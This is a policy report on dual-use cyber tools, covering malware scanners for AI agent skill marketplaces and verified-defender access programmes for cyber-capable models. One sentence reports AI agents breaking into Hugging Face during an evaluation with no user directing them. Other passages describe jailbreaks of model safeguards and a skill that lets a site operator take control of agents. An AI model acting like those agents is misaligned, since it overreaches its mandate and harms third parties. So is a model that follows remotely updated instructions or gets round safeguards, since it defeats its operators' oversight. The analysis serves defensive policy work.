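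The detector study tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, some real and some written for research. The table shows each scanner's best overall result. If a scanner used a language model, the result is from the model that worked best with it.

| Scanner | Where it was in use | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's fixed rules | ClawHub | 92.6% | 0% |
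| SkillSpector | ClawHub, SkillMD | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| A.I.G. | ClawHub | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-scanner | SkillMD | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skillscan-security | No marketplace | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| skill-vetter | No marketplace | 7.0% | 6.3% |

In these results, no scanner came close to perfect on both counts, and no marketplace was using the best one overall. A.I.G.'s verdicts were also unstable, changing for 64% of one set of real skills across three runs. The results do not measure ClawHub's final decisions, which also depend on ClawScan's risk analysis.

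Even a low rate of false alarms causes problems when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills and 160 are malicious, roughly the rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues found. A scanner as accurate as skill-vetter would catch 149 of them, but it would also flag about 6,290 harmless skills, or 42 for every malicious one it caught. The real ratio could be better, because the benign skills in the test included some that other researchers had mistaken for malware. Still, SkillSpector advises against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills it has audited. Users who see warnings on nearly half of all listings will probably learn to ignore them.

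The most common cause of false alarms was access to passwords, keys or local settings that the skill needed for its job. For example, one scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the company that issued it. Security tools often need this kind of access, so false alarms are likely to affect defenders more than other users. When Liu, Wang and colleagues checked their own scanner by hand, four of its eight false alarms were for legitimate security tools.

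Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces should also assess what a skill could do if something went wrong. They found 1,306 skills with high or critical exposure but no sign of malicious intent, and 315 that had both. Reading 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full turned up no missed threats, so the larger group is probably not hidden malware. Their company makes the scanner they used, and nobody outside it has checked the results. Marketplaces could still adopt the proposal on a small scale, starting with the 397 skills that can both read passwords or keys and send data out, which are few enough to review by hand.

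### Skills that help their users attack others

Most of these studies test whether a skill will harm the person who installs it. They differ in how they treat skills made for attacking other systems. Liu, Chen and colleagues counted penetration-testing tools as benign if they did what they claimed. None of the 157 skills they identified as malicious scanned networks, which suggests that a scanning skill is seldom designed to harm the person who installs it.

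Pandey and colleagues counted attack tools as threats, so the same penetration-testing skill could be a threat in their study and benign in the other. Attack tools were their largest category, at roughly a third of the 345 skills with any sign of a threat. That would be about 115 skills, or 1.8% of their sample. They say that whether such tools belong on a marketplace is "a policy question".

In another rough count, Liu, Wang and colleagues sorted 1,218 skills by purpose and put 89 (7%) in a category for security and authorised attack work. But they had chosen extra skills with rare vulnerabilities, and the category includes defensive scanners, so the true share of attack tools could be much lower. None of these figures measures how many people use such skills to attack systems without permission.

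ClawHub's rules are more detailed than the MCP registry's, which ban "hacking tools" without defining the term. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* allows defensive security tools if they are "framed for authorized review", preserve evidence and make clear when a person must approve an action. It bans skills whose main purpose is abuse, including bypassing logins, taking over accounts, monitoring people covertly and using leaked data. It does not name penetration testing, although a tester may need to bypass a login to show that it is weak.

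An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage*, from May 2026, told reviewers to pay more attention to complete abuse workflows than to isolated keywords, and to lean towards action when a skill was clearly optimised for "evasion, deception, or non-consensual use". But a reviewer who sees only the skill cannot tell whether its users will have the target's consent.

ClawHub's coherence test can favour accurately described security tools. In February 2026, ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) rated a security scanner benign with high confidence because its code and instructions matched its stated purpose. An accurately described attack tool could pass for the same reason, and the acceptable-use rule would then be the only obstacle.

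The audits on skills.sh also focus on the skill's contents. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *Acceptable Use* (2026), for example, passed a skill containing an organisation's policy guidelines because it had no scripts and linked only to the publisher's documents. This kind of audit helps users decide whether a skill is safe to install, but it doesn't show whether skills.sh would accept a working attack tool.

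### A password-testing skill

Suppose a developer publishes a skill called password-audit. The user gives it a file of hashed (scrambled) passwords from a company's login system. The skill runs a well-known password-guessing program already on the user's computer and lists the accounts with weak passwords. An administrator could use that list to decide who needs a new password, while an intruder who had stolen the file could use the same list to break into the accounts.

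| Check | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known malware | Pass | The files match no known malicious program |
| Hidden instructions | Pass | The skill does only what its description says |
| Theft of the user's data | Pass | The skill sends nothing to another computer |
| Coherence | Pass | A password tester would be expected to read password files and run commands |
| Acceptable use | Probably pass | The description limits it to authorised tests, and the skill saves a report and asks before it starts |

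The password-audit skill is safe for whoever installs it, so a scanner's approval of it is correct. ClawHub could mark the skill as powerful and advise users to read the findings first, but that would not stop an intruder from installing it.

Now suppose another developer publishes the same script as "leaked-password-cracker" and recommends it for stolen files. ClawHub's ban on using leaked data would probably apply, and removing the listing would have some value because the marketplace would no longer be promoting a crime. But an intruder could still install password-audit and ignore the sentence about authorisation. Under the test for differential restriction, the ban blocks everyone who wanted leaked-password-cracker, but nearly all of them can switch to password-audit.

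If ClawHub banned both versions, users could still run the password-guessing program directly. The skill mainly saves them from learning how, so a ban would hinder inexperienced intruders and junior administrators but have little effect on more skilled ones.

A company that ran the password test on its own servers could ask for proof of permission, as the operator of a hosted scanner can. But many administrators would rightly refuse to upload their staff's passwords, even hashed.

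### Signing, waiting periods and package firewalls

Marketplaces and companies can reduce some risks without judging what a skill is for, such as by rejecting anything that reviewers cannot read. ClawHub bans disguised installation commands, and it currently refuses skills that contain compiled Python code because A.I.G. cannot inspect it. An honest developer can usually comply by supplying the readable source.

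A *digital signature* on a skill, like one on an A2A agent card, would protect users from altered copies. It would not have stopped ClawHavoc, because the attackers published under their own accounts and could have signed their malicious skills. If marketplaces also verified publishers' identities, a banned attacker would find it harder to return under another name.

Pandey and colleagues propose that an independent assessor sign a statement of what a particular version of a skill can do. They have not tested the idea, and they acknowledge that the assessor could miss something.

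A signature on a skill also does not cover software that the skill downloads later. Of the 2,871 skills in the sample that depended on other software, 99% did not specify an exact version for at least one dependency, which could therefore change after the assessor signed the skill. A skill's instructions can change in the same way. Snyk describes a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that told agents to check the site regularly for new versions of their instructions. Snyk warned that Moltbook's operator could use this to take control of agents belonging to 1.5 million users.

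A *waiting period* protects users against malware discovered soon after its release. Some package managers, the programs that install software libraries, can refuse any version less than a few days old. ClawHub's original one-week rule applied to the publisher's account instead, so people could install a new skill as soon as it appeared.

Suppose a company waits seven days before installing any new skill. The wait protects the company if the marketplace removes a malicious skill on the third day, but not if removal takes nine days. The rule depends on scanners and researchers examining new skills during the wait, which they can do without putting users at risk. The wait also delays urgent security fixes by a week, so the company needs a way to make exceptions.

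A *package firewall*, such as GitHub's for npm, checks packages before they reach a developer's computer. A company can use one to block known malicious packages for all its staff, rather than relying on each person to check. A firewall for skills could work the same way, but it would protect only computers whose downloads pass through it.

All of these measures protect the people who install skills, and through them their employers and customers. They would not keep password-audit from an intruder. Its developer could sign it, it would still be available after any waiting period, and it would not be on a list of malware. Intruders who used the same safeguards would also be better protected against malicious skills. Defenders probably still gain more overall, because far more people install skills for honest work than for attacks, but they gain by having fewer infected computers, while attackers'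 tools work as well as before.

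## Cyber models limited to verified defenders

Once a developer has published a skill, an exploit or an attack framework, copies survive even if the original host removes it. The language model that drives these tools is easier to control. The most capable models run on computers owned by their makers or by approved cloud providers, and every request goes through an account. A model company can therefore leave the tools open and restrict who may use its model for security work. Since April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each reserved some cyber capabilities for defenders they have verified. These programmes come closer to favouring defenders than a ban on tools does, but the advantage shrinks as other models catch up, and it helps only if people fix the flaws that defenders find.

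### Promote, manage or deny access

In 2025 researchers set out a strategy called *differential access*, in which AI developers decide who can use advanced cyber capabilities so as to give defenders an advantage. Many defenders lack the staff or money to use a new model even when they are allowed to, so developers should also help chosen defenders adopt it. The strategy has three versions, and the choice between them depends mainly on how much damage attackers could do with the model.

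| Approach | When it fits | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Low-risk capabilities, or ones that open models already match | Anyone, with extra help for some defenders | Attackers can use the model too |
| Manage access | Medium or high risk | Verified users, in tiers | Checks are slow and complicated, and poorer defenders may fall behind |
| Deny by default | Extreme risk, such as a model that gives minor criminals the abilities of a state | A few selected defenders | Everyone else is unprepared if attackers get an equivalent |

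A developer can estimate the risk by testing the model on tasks of increasing difficulty. The suggested scale comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skills of a well-resourced state). A model's level is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another is rated 5.

Choosing the defenders means judging how many other people depend on an organisation's security and how well the organisation could use and protect the model. The maker of a major operating system does well on both. A water utility is just as critical to its customers but may have nobody who could run such a model safely, so it might do better to rely on a security supplier that has access. Small security firms and independent researchers are less critical individually, but their work can protect many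 others.

The capability should also suit the defender's job. A model that finds unknown flaws is more useful to a software maker than to a power company's incident response team. Under the strictest option, a developer or government could keep the model to itself and offer simulated attacks as a service, so that defenders get the results without access to the model.

### Anthropic's Glasswing and verification programmes

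Anthropic tightly restricted access at first. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it had no plans for a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners that received the model, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it on their own code and on open-source software, with up to $100 million in credits. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

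In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet its security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

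A week later Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 runs with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. At launch, when a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user. Anthropic released Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards, only to Glasswing partners. It keeps the traffic on both models for 30 days so it can investigate attacks that span many requests.

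Classifiers respond to the content of a request, so they hinder both attackers and defenders who ask for the same thing. Anthropic reported that its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but most sessions have nothing to do with security, and a penetration tester would presumably trigger them far more often. In September the company began letting a newer version, Fable 5.1, look for vulnerabilities. The company still expected to redirect penetration testing and exploit writing to other models, according to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026).

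Verification lets approved defenders past safeguards that still apply to everyone else. In October Anthropic reorganised its verification programme into three tiers. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the general models still block most cyber work, so most professional testers will need to apply. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

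| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Main checks | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Also evidence of expertise, such as an accreditation or a past test report | Also authority to test such systems, with a review involving the US government |
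| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Anthropic forbids some activities at every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working. It also retains users' data to watch for misuse, although some organisations are exempt for internal work.

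An organisation that wants Red Team Access for its own testers must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Port scanners and MCP servers can't detect that approval, and Anthropic doesn't see it for each target either, because the applicant makes a general promise. But the applicant has given its name and business registration, and can lose access if it breaks the promise.

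### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI restricts security work by ordinary users of GPT-5.6 Sol in two ways. Its filters screen their requests, and the model's training makes it refuse some of those that get through. Since 10 August 2026, OpenAI's access programme, Daybreak, has had a tier for each restriction. Daybreak Blue removes the filters, and Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less often and to do better at tasks such as developing exploits.

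OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes an internal test of how often three versions of GPT-5.6 completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. Ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, Sol with Daybreak Blue 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Blue therefore makes almost no difference to the most offensive work. OpenAI recommends it for jobs such as incident response and malware analysis, which the test did not cover.

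Much of Red's advantage comes from fewer refusals rather than greater skill. Poireault (2026) reported in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that the new model beat OpenAI's other models at every task, but in OpenAI's own results GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding and reporting vulnerabilities. With Blue access, Sol also did best on a hard exploit-writing test under the standard limit on steps. An attacker who got past Sol's safeguards would therefore have most of what OpenAI reserves for approved users.

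OpenAI accepts individuals as well as organisations. It verifies their identity, restricts them to approved uses, requires legal attestations and monitors their accounts. Since September, individuals have also had to log in with a hardware security key. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports thousands of users in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces.

### Google's Fairwind Program

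Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber on 2 September 2026, only to members of its new Fairwind Program. The programme gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose software many others rely on (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). It had more than 650 partners at launch.

Google checks each organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* also requires a login method that resists phishing, in which a fake website or message tricks someone into giving away a password. Partners may give access only to their own cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. They must track employees' use and cannot share or resell the model. They may simulate attacks, take software apart to see how it works and analyse malware, but only for defence or academic research.

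Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber has looser cyber safeguards than the public Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google prioritized fixing flaws over exploiting them when developing it, according to *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*. If this worked, a stolen account would be less useful to an attacker than access to a model built to write exploits, although attacks, like fixes, start with finding a flaw. As evidence of results, Google gives comparisons rather than a count of fixes. For example, its Chrome security team got 2.6 times as many correct patches from the model as from the best commercial alternatives.

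### How long the head start lasts

Exclusive access favours defenders only until attackers can use equally good models. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

The size of Mythos Preview's lead over other models varies by skill. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, but that they missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse at exploiting what they found. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, however, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* on Schneier on Security that it is simply untrue that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models.

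Rivals caught up quickly on one measure of finding flaws, CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 86.2% in September, which SC Media reported was better than Mythos 5.

Carrying out a whole attack is harder. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated attacks that the UK AI Security Institute was using in the spring. In August, OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, Astra, after it showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

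If a rival company also restricts or delays its model, attackers don't gain a substitute. New models can also renew defenders' head start. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so a model like Astra would probably give approved defenders a new advantage if they received it before anyone else. Defenders can keep renewing their lead this way for as long as the leading companies stay ahead of open-weight models and the companies' safeguards hold.

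The safeguards have held up fairly well but not perfectly. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief first trial. Anthropic thinks people will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, but it hopes to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect the attack first.

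To see how the end of the lead affects the test for differential restriction, suppose verification blocks 95% of attackers and 15% of defenders. At first, only 10% of the people it blocks can find an equally good model. Later somebody releases an open-weight equivalent, and 90% of the blocked attackers start using it. Only 40% of the blocked defenders do, because some lack the hardware and others have employers that won't approve it.

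| | Attackers' use prevented | Defenders' use prevented |
|---|---|---|
| During the lead | 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% | 0.15 × 0.9 = 13.5% |
| After an open-weight equivalent | 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% | 0.15 × 0.6 = 9% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the same checks can go from strongly favouring defenders to being almost neutral even if the company changes nothing. A model company would need to loosen its rules as open models improve, as the 2025 strategy also recommends.

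### Stolen accounts and insiders

Verification makes approved accounts worth stealing. It also concentrates the strongest capabilities in organisations that state-backed attackers already want to break into. VKTR, a technology site, ran a headline about an unauthorised group reportedly getting access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" within days of its launch. How the group got in isn't clear from the headline, but vetting alone can't prevent this kind of failure.

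The companies have responded with stricter account security. Anthropic's Defense Access requires users to replace their access keys at least every seven days. In the earlier case, an intruder used a stolen key for about three weeks; this rule would have cut them off after a week at most, unless they could steal the replacement too. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow fixed keys. For Red Team Access, organisations must also confirm that they control their testers' devices and restrict outgoing network connections.

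An insider is harder to stop, because a dishonest employee at a vetted testing company has a real account, a plausible job and a good reason to ask for exploits. Background checks and caps on the number of users reduce the risk. Monitoring may detect an employee who goes beyond the company's contracts, but only if the reviewer knows what those contracts cover. Anthropic exempts some customers from data retention, which makes monitoring harder. It is developing a system that would let eligible customers keep the data in storage they control while allowing checks for misuse.

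Vetting users also does not prevent harm that no user intends. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a malicious user directing them.

### Small organisations and foreign defenders

Safeguards can also hinder defenders during an emergency. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Poireault that responders to the Hugging Face break-in had been unable to use frontier models, a gap he thought Daybreak Blue would close. Axios also reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. A two-day wait for approval is long for a company whose network is under attack, so defenders need to apply before an attack.

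The first rounds of access went mostly to large organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. There was a case for starting with large organisations, because a fix in a major operating system protects millions of people who never apply for access. But a regional hospital also runs specialised software that the early partners may never examine.

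Access has become easier to get since then. Anthropic accepts small testing firms that have existed for a year, have two certified testers and can show recent work. Individuals can verify their identity with a photo ID, but they can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover developing exploits. An independent researcher whose job is to write exploits is therefore in much the same position as one who can't pass Fortra's vetting for Cobalt Strike. OpenAI, however, will consider individuals for Daybreak Red.

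Cost also affects which defenders can use these models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads), compared with $25 for Mythos Preview. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, mainly for utilities, local governments, community banks, open-source developers and others with few resources. It aims for recipients to use this support within six months. Anthropic has a $35 million fund of credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

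Many small organisations could not use a cyber model well even if it were free, so OpenAI and Anthropic rely on intermediaries to reach them. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which only a security company has access to the model and its customers receive the service. Anthropic allows something similar if the provider's staff review the work and the customer never prompts the model. Organisations that would fail the verification checks can therefore benefit without each having an account that someone could steal, though they have to pay the intermediary.

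Foreign defenders face a different uncertainty, because a US export order could cut off their access. OpenAI has access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions, and Glasswing's members come from more than 15 countries. But the US export order that led to the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from access, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

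Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the reason for the order. As Anthropic understood it, officials had learned of a jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had seen the jailbreak expose only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. If that account is right, the government treated an ordinary defensive task as evidence of danger, as classifiers can do with dual-use requests. But Anthropic had an interest in restoring its product, and the government had not given the company details in writing.

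By 2 July the Commerce Department had lifted the order. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) notes that a group of US organisations had already regained Mythos 5 under a separate approval. A hospital in Munich could reasonably conclude that it should not depend on an American model for its defence. The US government's role in reviewing Specialized Access may add to that worry, even for applicants with nothing to hide.

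### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Access to a better model improves security only if someone repairs the flaws it finds. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first month or so, and those that own their code could often fix them quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Repairs are much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers.

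According to Anthropic's May update, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws, of which it rated 6,202 as serious. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 1,587 were real. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. A low number of fixes was to be expected, because many reports were recent and the usual deadline is 90 days. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

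In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the public records again when the project was almost five months old. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can look up the same records.

| Records | Flaws | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, serious open-source flaws, May 2026 | 530 reported to maintainers | 75 | 14% |
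| Anthropic's public ledger after almost five months | 2,736 listed | 202 | 7% |
| OpenAI's open-source project | 1,885 issues identified | 458 patches accepted | 24% |

The shares are not directly comparable because the rows cover different stages and different kinds of flaw, and one patch may fix several issues. Garrity emphasises that the 202 fixes amount to 0.8% of all 26,153 findings, but most of those findings had not yet gone through human review, and some will turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's records are also inconsistent, with 421 flaws listed as patched on its dashboard, more than twice as many as in the ledger.

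Even the higher number works out at only about 84 fixes a month since April. In May Anthropic estimated that its open-source findings included nearly 3,900 serious flaws. At 84 fixes a month, maintainers would need almost four years to fix them all, far longer than any plausible head start. The rate of fixes should rise, but the number of findings will also grow.

Claude overstates the severity of flaws, which makes its ratings less useful to maintainers deciding where to start. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. A volunteer who receives 50 reports marked urgent, half of them wrongly, may work more slowly than one who receives only the 25 that are urgent.

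Maintainers had accepted 69% of the 661 patches produced by OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, according to the web page for OpenAI's *Daybreak*. This share may be higher because the project pays security researchers to check each finding, remove duplicates, and write and test a fix before asking the maintainer to accept it. This suggests that a programme meant to help defenders should spend as much on repair as on discovery.

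Early discovery still has value when patching is slow. An attacker with an equivalent model would find many of the same flaws, so each one that a maintainer fixes first is one fewer to exploit. But attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, which leaves users who delay installing it more exposed than before. A long list of unfixed flaws would also be valuable to a thief. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October, when it began a new programme to support defenders, that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

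### The case for open defensive tools

Some of these problems would disappear if defenders had good models and tools that anyone could download. A hospital could run them on its own computers without sending details of its security weaknesses to a company, waiting for approval or worrying about an export order. Independent researchers could test how well they worked, which would help settle arguments like the one over Mythos Preview. And if attackers already have an open-weight model of equal strength, keeping a similar one from defenders achieves very little.

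The main argument against releasing a model openly is that nobody can reverse it. When Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX, copies kept spreading. A company that finds a problem with a hosted model can change its safeguards or suspend accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model can only ask people to stop using it. This is a strong reason to delay releasing a model that is well ahead of what attackers have, but it becomes a weak one once attackers have caught up.

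Developers can also open up some parts of a system and restrict others. Cisco has published the specification of its system for finding and evaluating flaws, so that other defenders can build their own. Google lets any of its cloud customers use CodeMender, an agent that repairs code, with publicly available models, and reserves only the specialised cyber model for Fairwind partners. Attackers can also learn from such tools, but the tools contribute less to an attack than the strongest model would, and they remain useful to defenders who fail the checks.

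Providers could also share a model's results instead of the model itself. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. Maintainers can learn about flaws in their software without passing the checks for a cyber model, and attackers get no access to the model. The service would still need to verify that whoever requests a scan maintains the project, much as a hosted port scanner can require proof that its users control a domain.

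## Whether tooling has to be neutral

Opponents of restricting dual-use tools often argue that the tools have to serve attackers and defenders alike. The seven cases largely support this for code that anyone can copy, but not for products and services that a company keeps supplying to customers it can identify. It is less clear who gains when both sides get better tools. One theory is that attackers gain at first and defenders later, but this assumes that defenders deal with every flaw they find, and in 2026 many can't keep up.

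### The seven cases compared

| Case | What someone restricted | What they could see | Substitutes | Cost to legitimate users | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Publication, research grants and DNA orders | The manuscript or proposal; for DNA, the sequence and the customer | Few for DNA, mainly suppliers that do not screen and older benchtop machines | 40 suspended projects, and extra checks on orders | Tests of screening tools, but no count of misuse prevented |
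| Export controls | Foreign sales of spyware consoles and similar software | The product, buyer, country and stated use | Other vendors, and published code | Research put off by the 2013 wording, and paperwork since | Some vendors lost licences or faced charges, but nobody has shown that abuse fell |
| GitHub | Exploits that attackers fetch from the site during an attack | The code, account and downloads | Easy to find on other sites | Small under the written policy, larger for people suspended without a clear reason | No measurement |
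| Cobalt Strike and AI frameworks | Sales and cracked copies of Cobalt Strike; official downloads of ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI | The buyer and the licence; for free downloads, almost nothing | Old copies, forks and free programs such as Sliver | Almost none for Fortra's customers; other testers lost the official free versions | 80% fewer unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike, by Fortra's count; attacks with ARTEX kept spreading |
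| MCP registry | Listings of servers | The publisher's account or domain, and a short description | Package sites still host the programs | Doubt over what counts as a hacking tool | None either way |
| ClawHub | Malicious skills, and skills mainly meant for abuse | The instructions, scripts and publisher | Near-copies, and the programs that the skills run | False alarms, especially for security tools | Scanners catch much malware in tests; no data on attackers' use of dual-use skills |
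| Cyber models | The strongest security abilities of hosted models | The verified user, and requests over time | Hard to find at first, easier as other models catch up | Waiting, refusals and limits on individuals | A large gap between what public and approved versions will do, but no count of attacks prevented |

The test for differential restriction requires the blocked share and the rate of substitution for both attackers and defenders, and none of the seven cases has all of these numbers. The action against Cobalt Strike comes closest. Service providers took 86% of the flagged addresses offline, and licensed customers lost almost nothing, but nobody counted how many criminals rented another server or moved to Sliver. OpenAI's test of its own models measures how much the company withholds from the public, but not how many attackers get around the safeguards or use another company's model.

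Deleting a registry entry or withdrawing a free framework blocks both attackers and defenders, and we have little reason to expect attackers to be worse at finding substitutes. But checking licences, customers or accounts can block one group more than the other, so it has a better chance of working even when substitutes exist.

The drawbacks of restriction are easier to document than the benefits, partly because people who are harmed by it, such as a biologist who loses a grant, can complain in public. A criminal who abandons an attack for lack of a tool has no reason to tell anyone. The gaps in the last column are therefore only weak evidence that the restrictions failed.

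### The case that neutrality is unavoidable

A tool's code does not show its user's purpose. The permission that makes a port scan legitimate is in a contract or an email, so better analysis of the scanner will not reveal it.

Removing a tool also leaves existing copies in place, as attackers' continued use of ARTEX showed. An open standard such as MCP is even harder to restrict, because attackers can ignore any requirement its maintainers add.

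If these points are right, restrictions may hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders tend to follow rules that attackers ignore. Hewlett-Packard, for example, withdrew from a hacking contest because of the Wassenaar controls, which would have done little to deter a criminal.

The objection about power would hold even if restrictions worked well. Whoever decides which purposes are legitimate gains influence over other people's research. Microsoft owns the site that removed an exploit for a Microsoft product. A few American companies decide which hospitals and testing firms may use the strongest cyber models, and the US government has already ordered one of them to cut off foreign users. A researcher whose findings might embarrass a vendor or a ministry has good reason to want tools that don't require anyone's approval.

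These arguments are strong, but they do not cover every kind of restriction. Fortra could act against cracked copies without knowing what their users intended, because it could tell which copies had a licence. Copies of a framework remain in circulation after it is withdrawn, but users of a hosted model never receive a copy. Leaving a tool unrestricted is also an exercise of power over other people. One anonymous developer decided to make ARTEX available to everyone, and the organisations that attackers later used it against had no say in that decision.

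Researchers who publish attack tools often justify it as a way to prepare defenders. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that they also tend to say their prototypes don't yet work well enough for real criminals. That reassurance depended on the models of the time, and it is hard to repeat now that state-backed groups use a free framework in real intrusions.

### The case that design and timing can favour defenders

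The political theorist Langdon Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argued that a design can benefit some people and exclude others before anyone decides how to use it. In the essay's best-known example, Winner wrote that the planner Robert Moses had bridges on Long Island built low to keep out buses, and with them poor and Black visitors. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed this story.

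Another of Winner's examples does not depend on anyone's motives. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although production rose. Winner knew of nobody who thought the developers had planned this, but the machine still favoured large farms over small ones.

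Agent protocols involve similar choices. MCP's July 2026 revision made it harder for a server's operator to notice an attack that spans many requests, but easier for a company to check what its own agents send. Both changes apply to everyone who adopts the new version, but they matter more to some than to others. Winner also observed that people have the most freedom to choose a design when they first introduce it, because users later build habits and investments around it. MCP's maintainers can still revise the protocol, but each change now has to work for thousands of existing servers.

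Winner went further and asked whether some technologies require a particular distribution of power, or at least fit well with one. A hosted model fits well with central control because every request goes to the company that runs it, while a downloadable program is hard for anyone to control. This supports the idea that companies can restrict hosted models, but also the objection about power. Winner warned that widespread use of plutonium fuel could lead to background checks and covert surveillance, justified as preventing theft. Access to the strongest cyber models already involves identity checks, stored records and, in some cases, government review.

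A second argument is about the order in which technologies arrive. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues proposed in *Differential technology development*, first circulated in 2022, that governments and funders try to influence the relative timing of technologies so that some reduce the risks from others. Governments have already done this by promoting low-emission energy to reduce the harm from fossil fuels. The approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to have some influence over when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

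*Differential technology development* does not require withholding anything. A funder could pay for better tools to repair software, or for rewriting old programs in safer programming languages. Attackers could download those tools too, but they would gain little, and a repaired flaw stays repaired even after attackers' tools improve. Project Glasswing used timing more directly by giving selected defenders a model before attackers had an equivalent.

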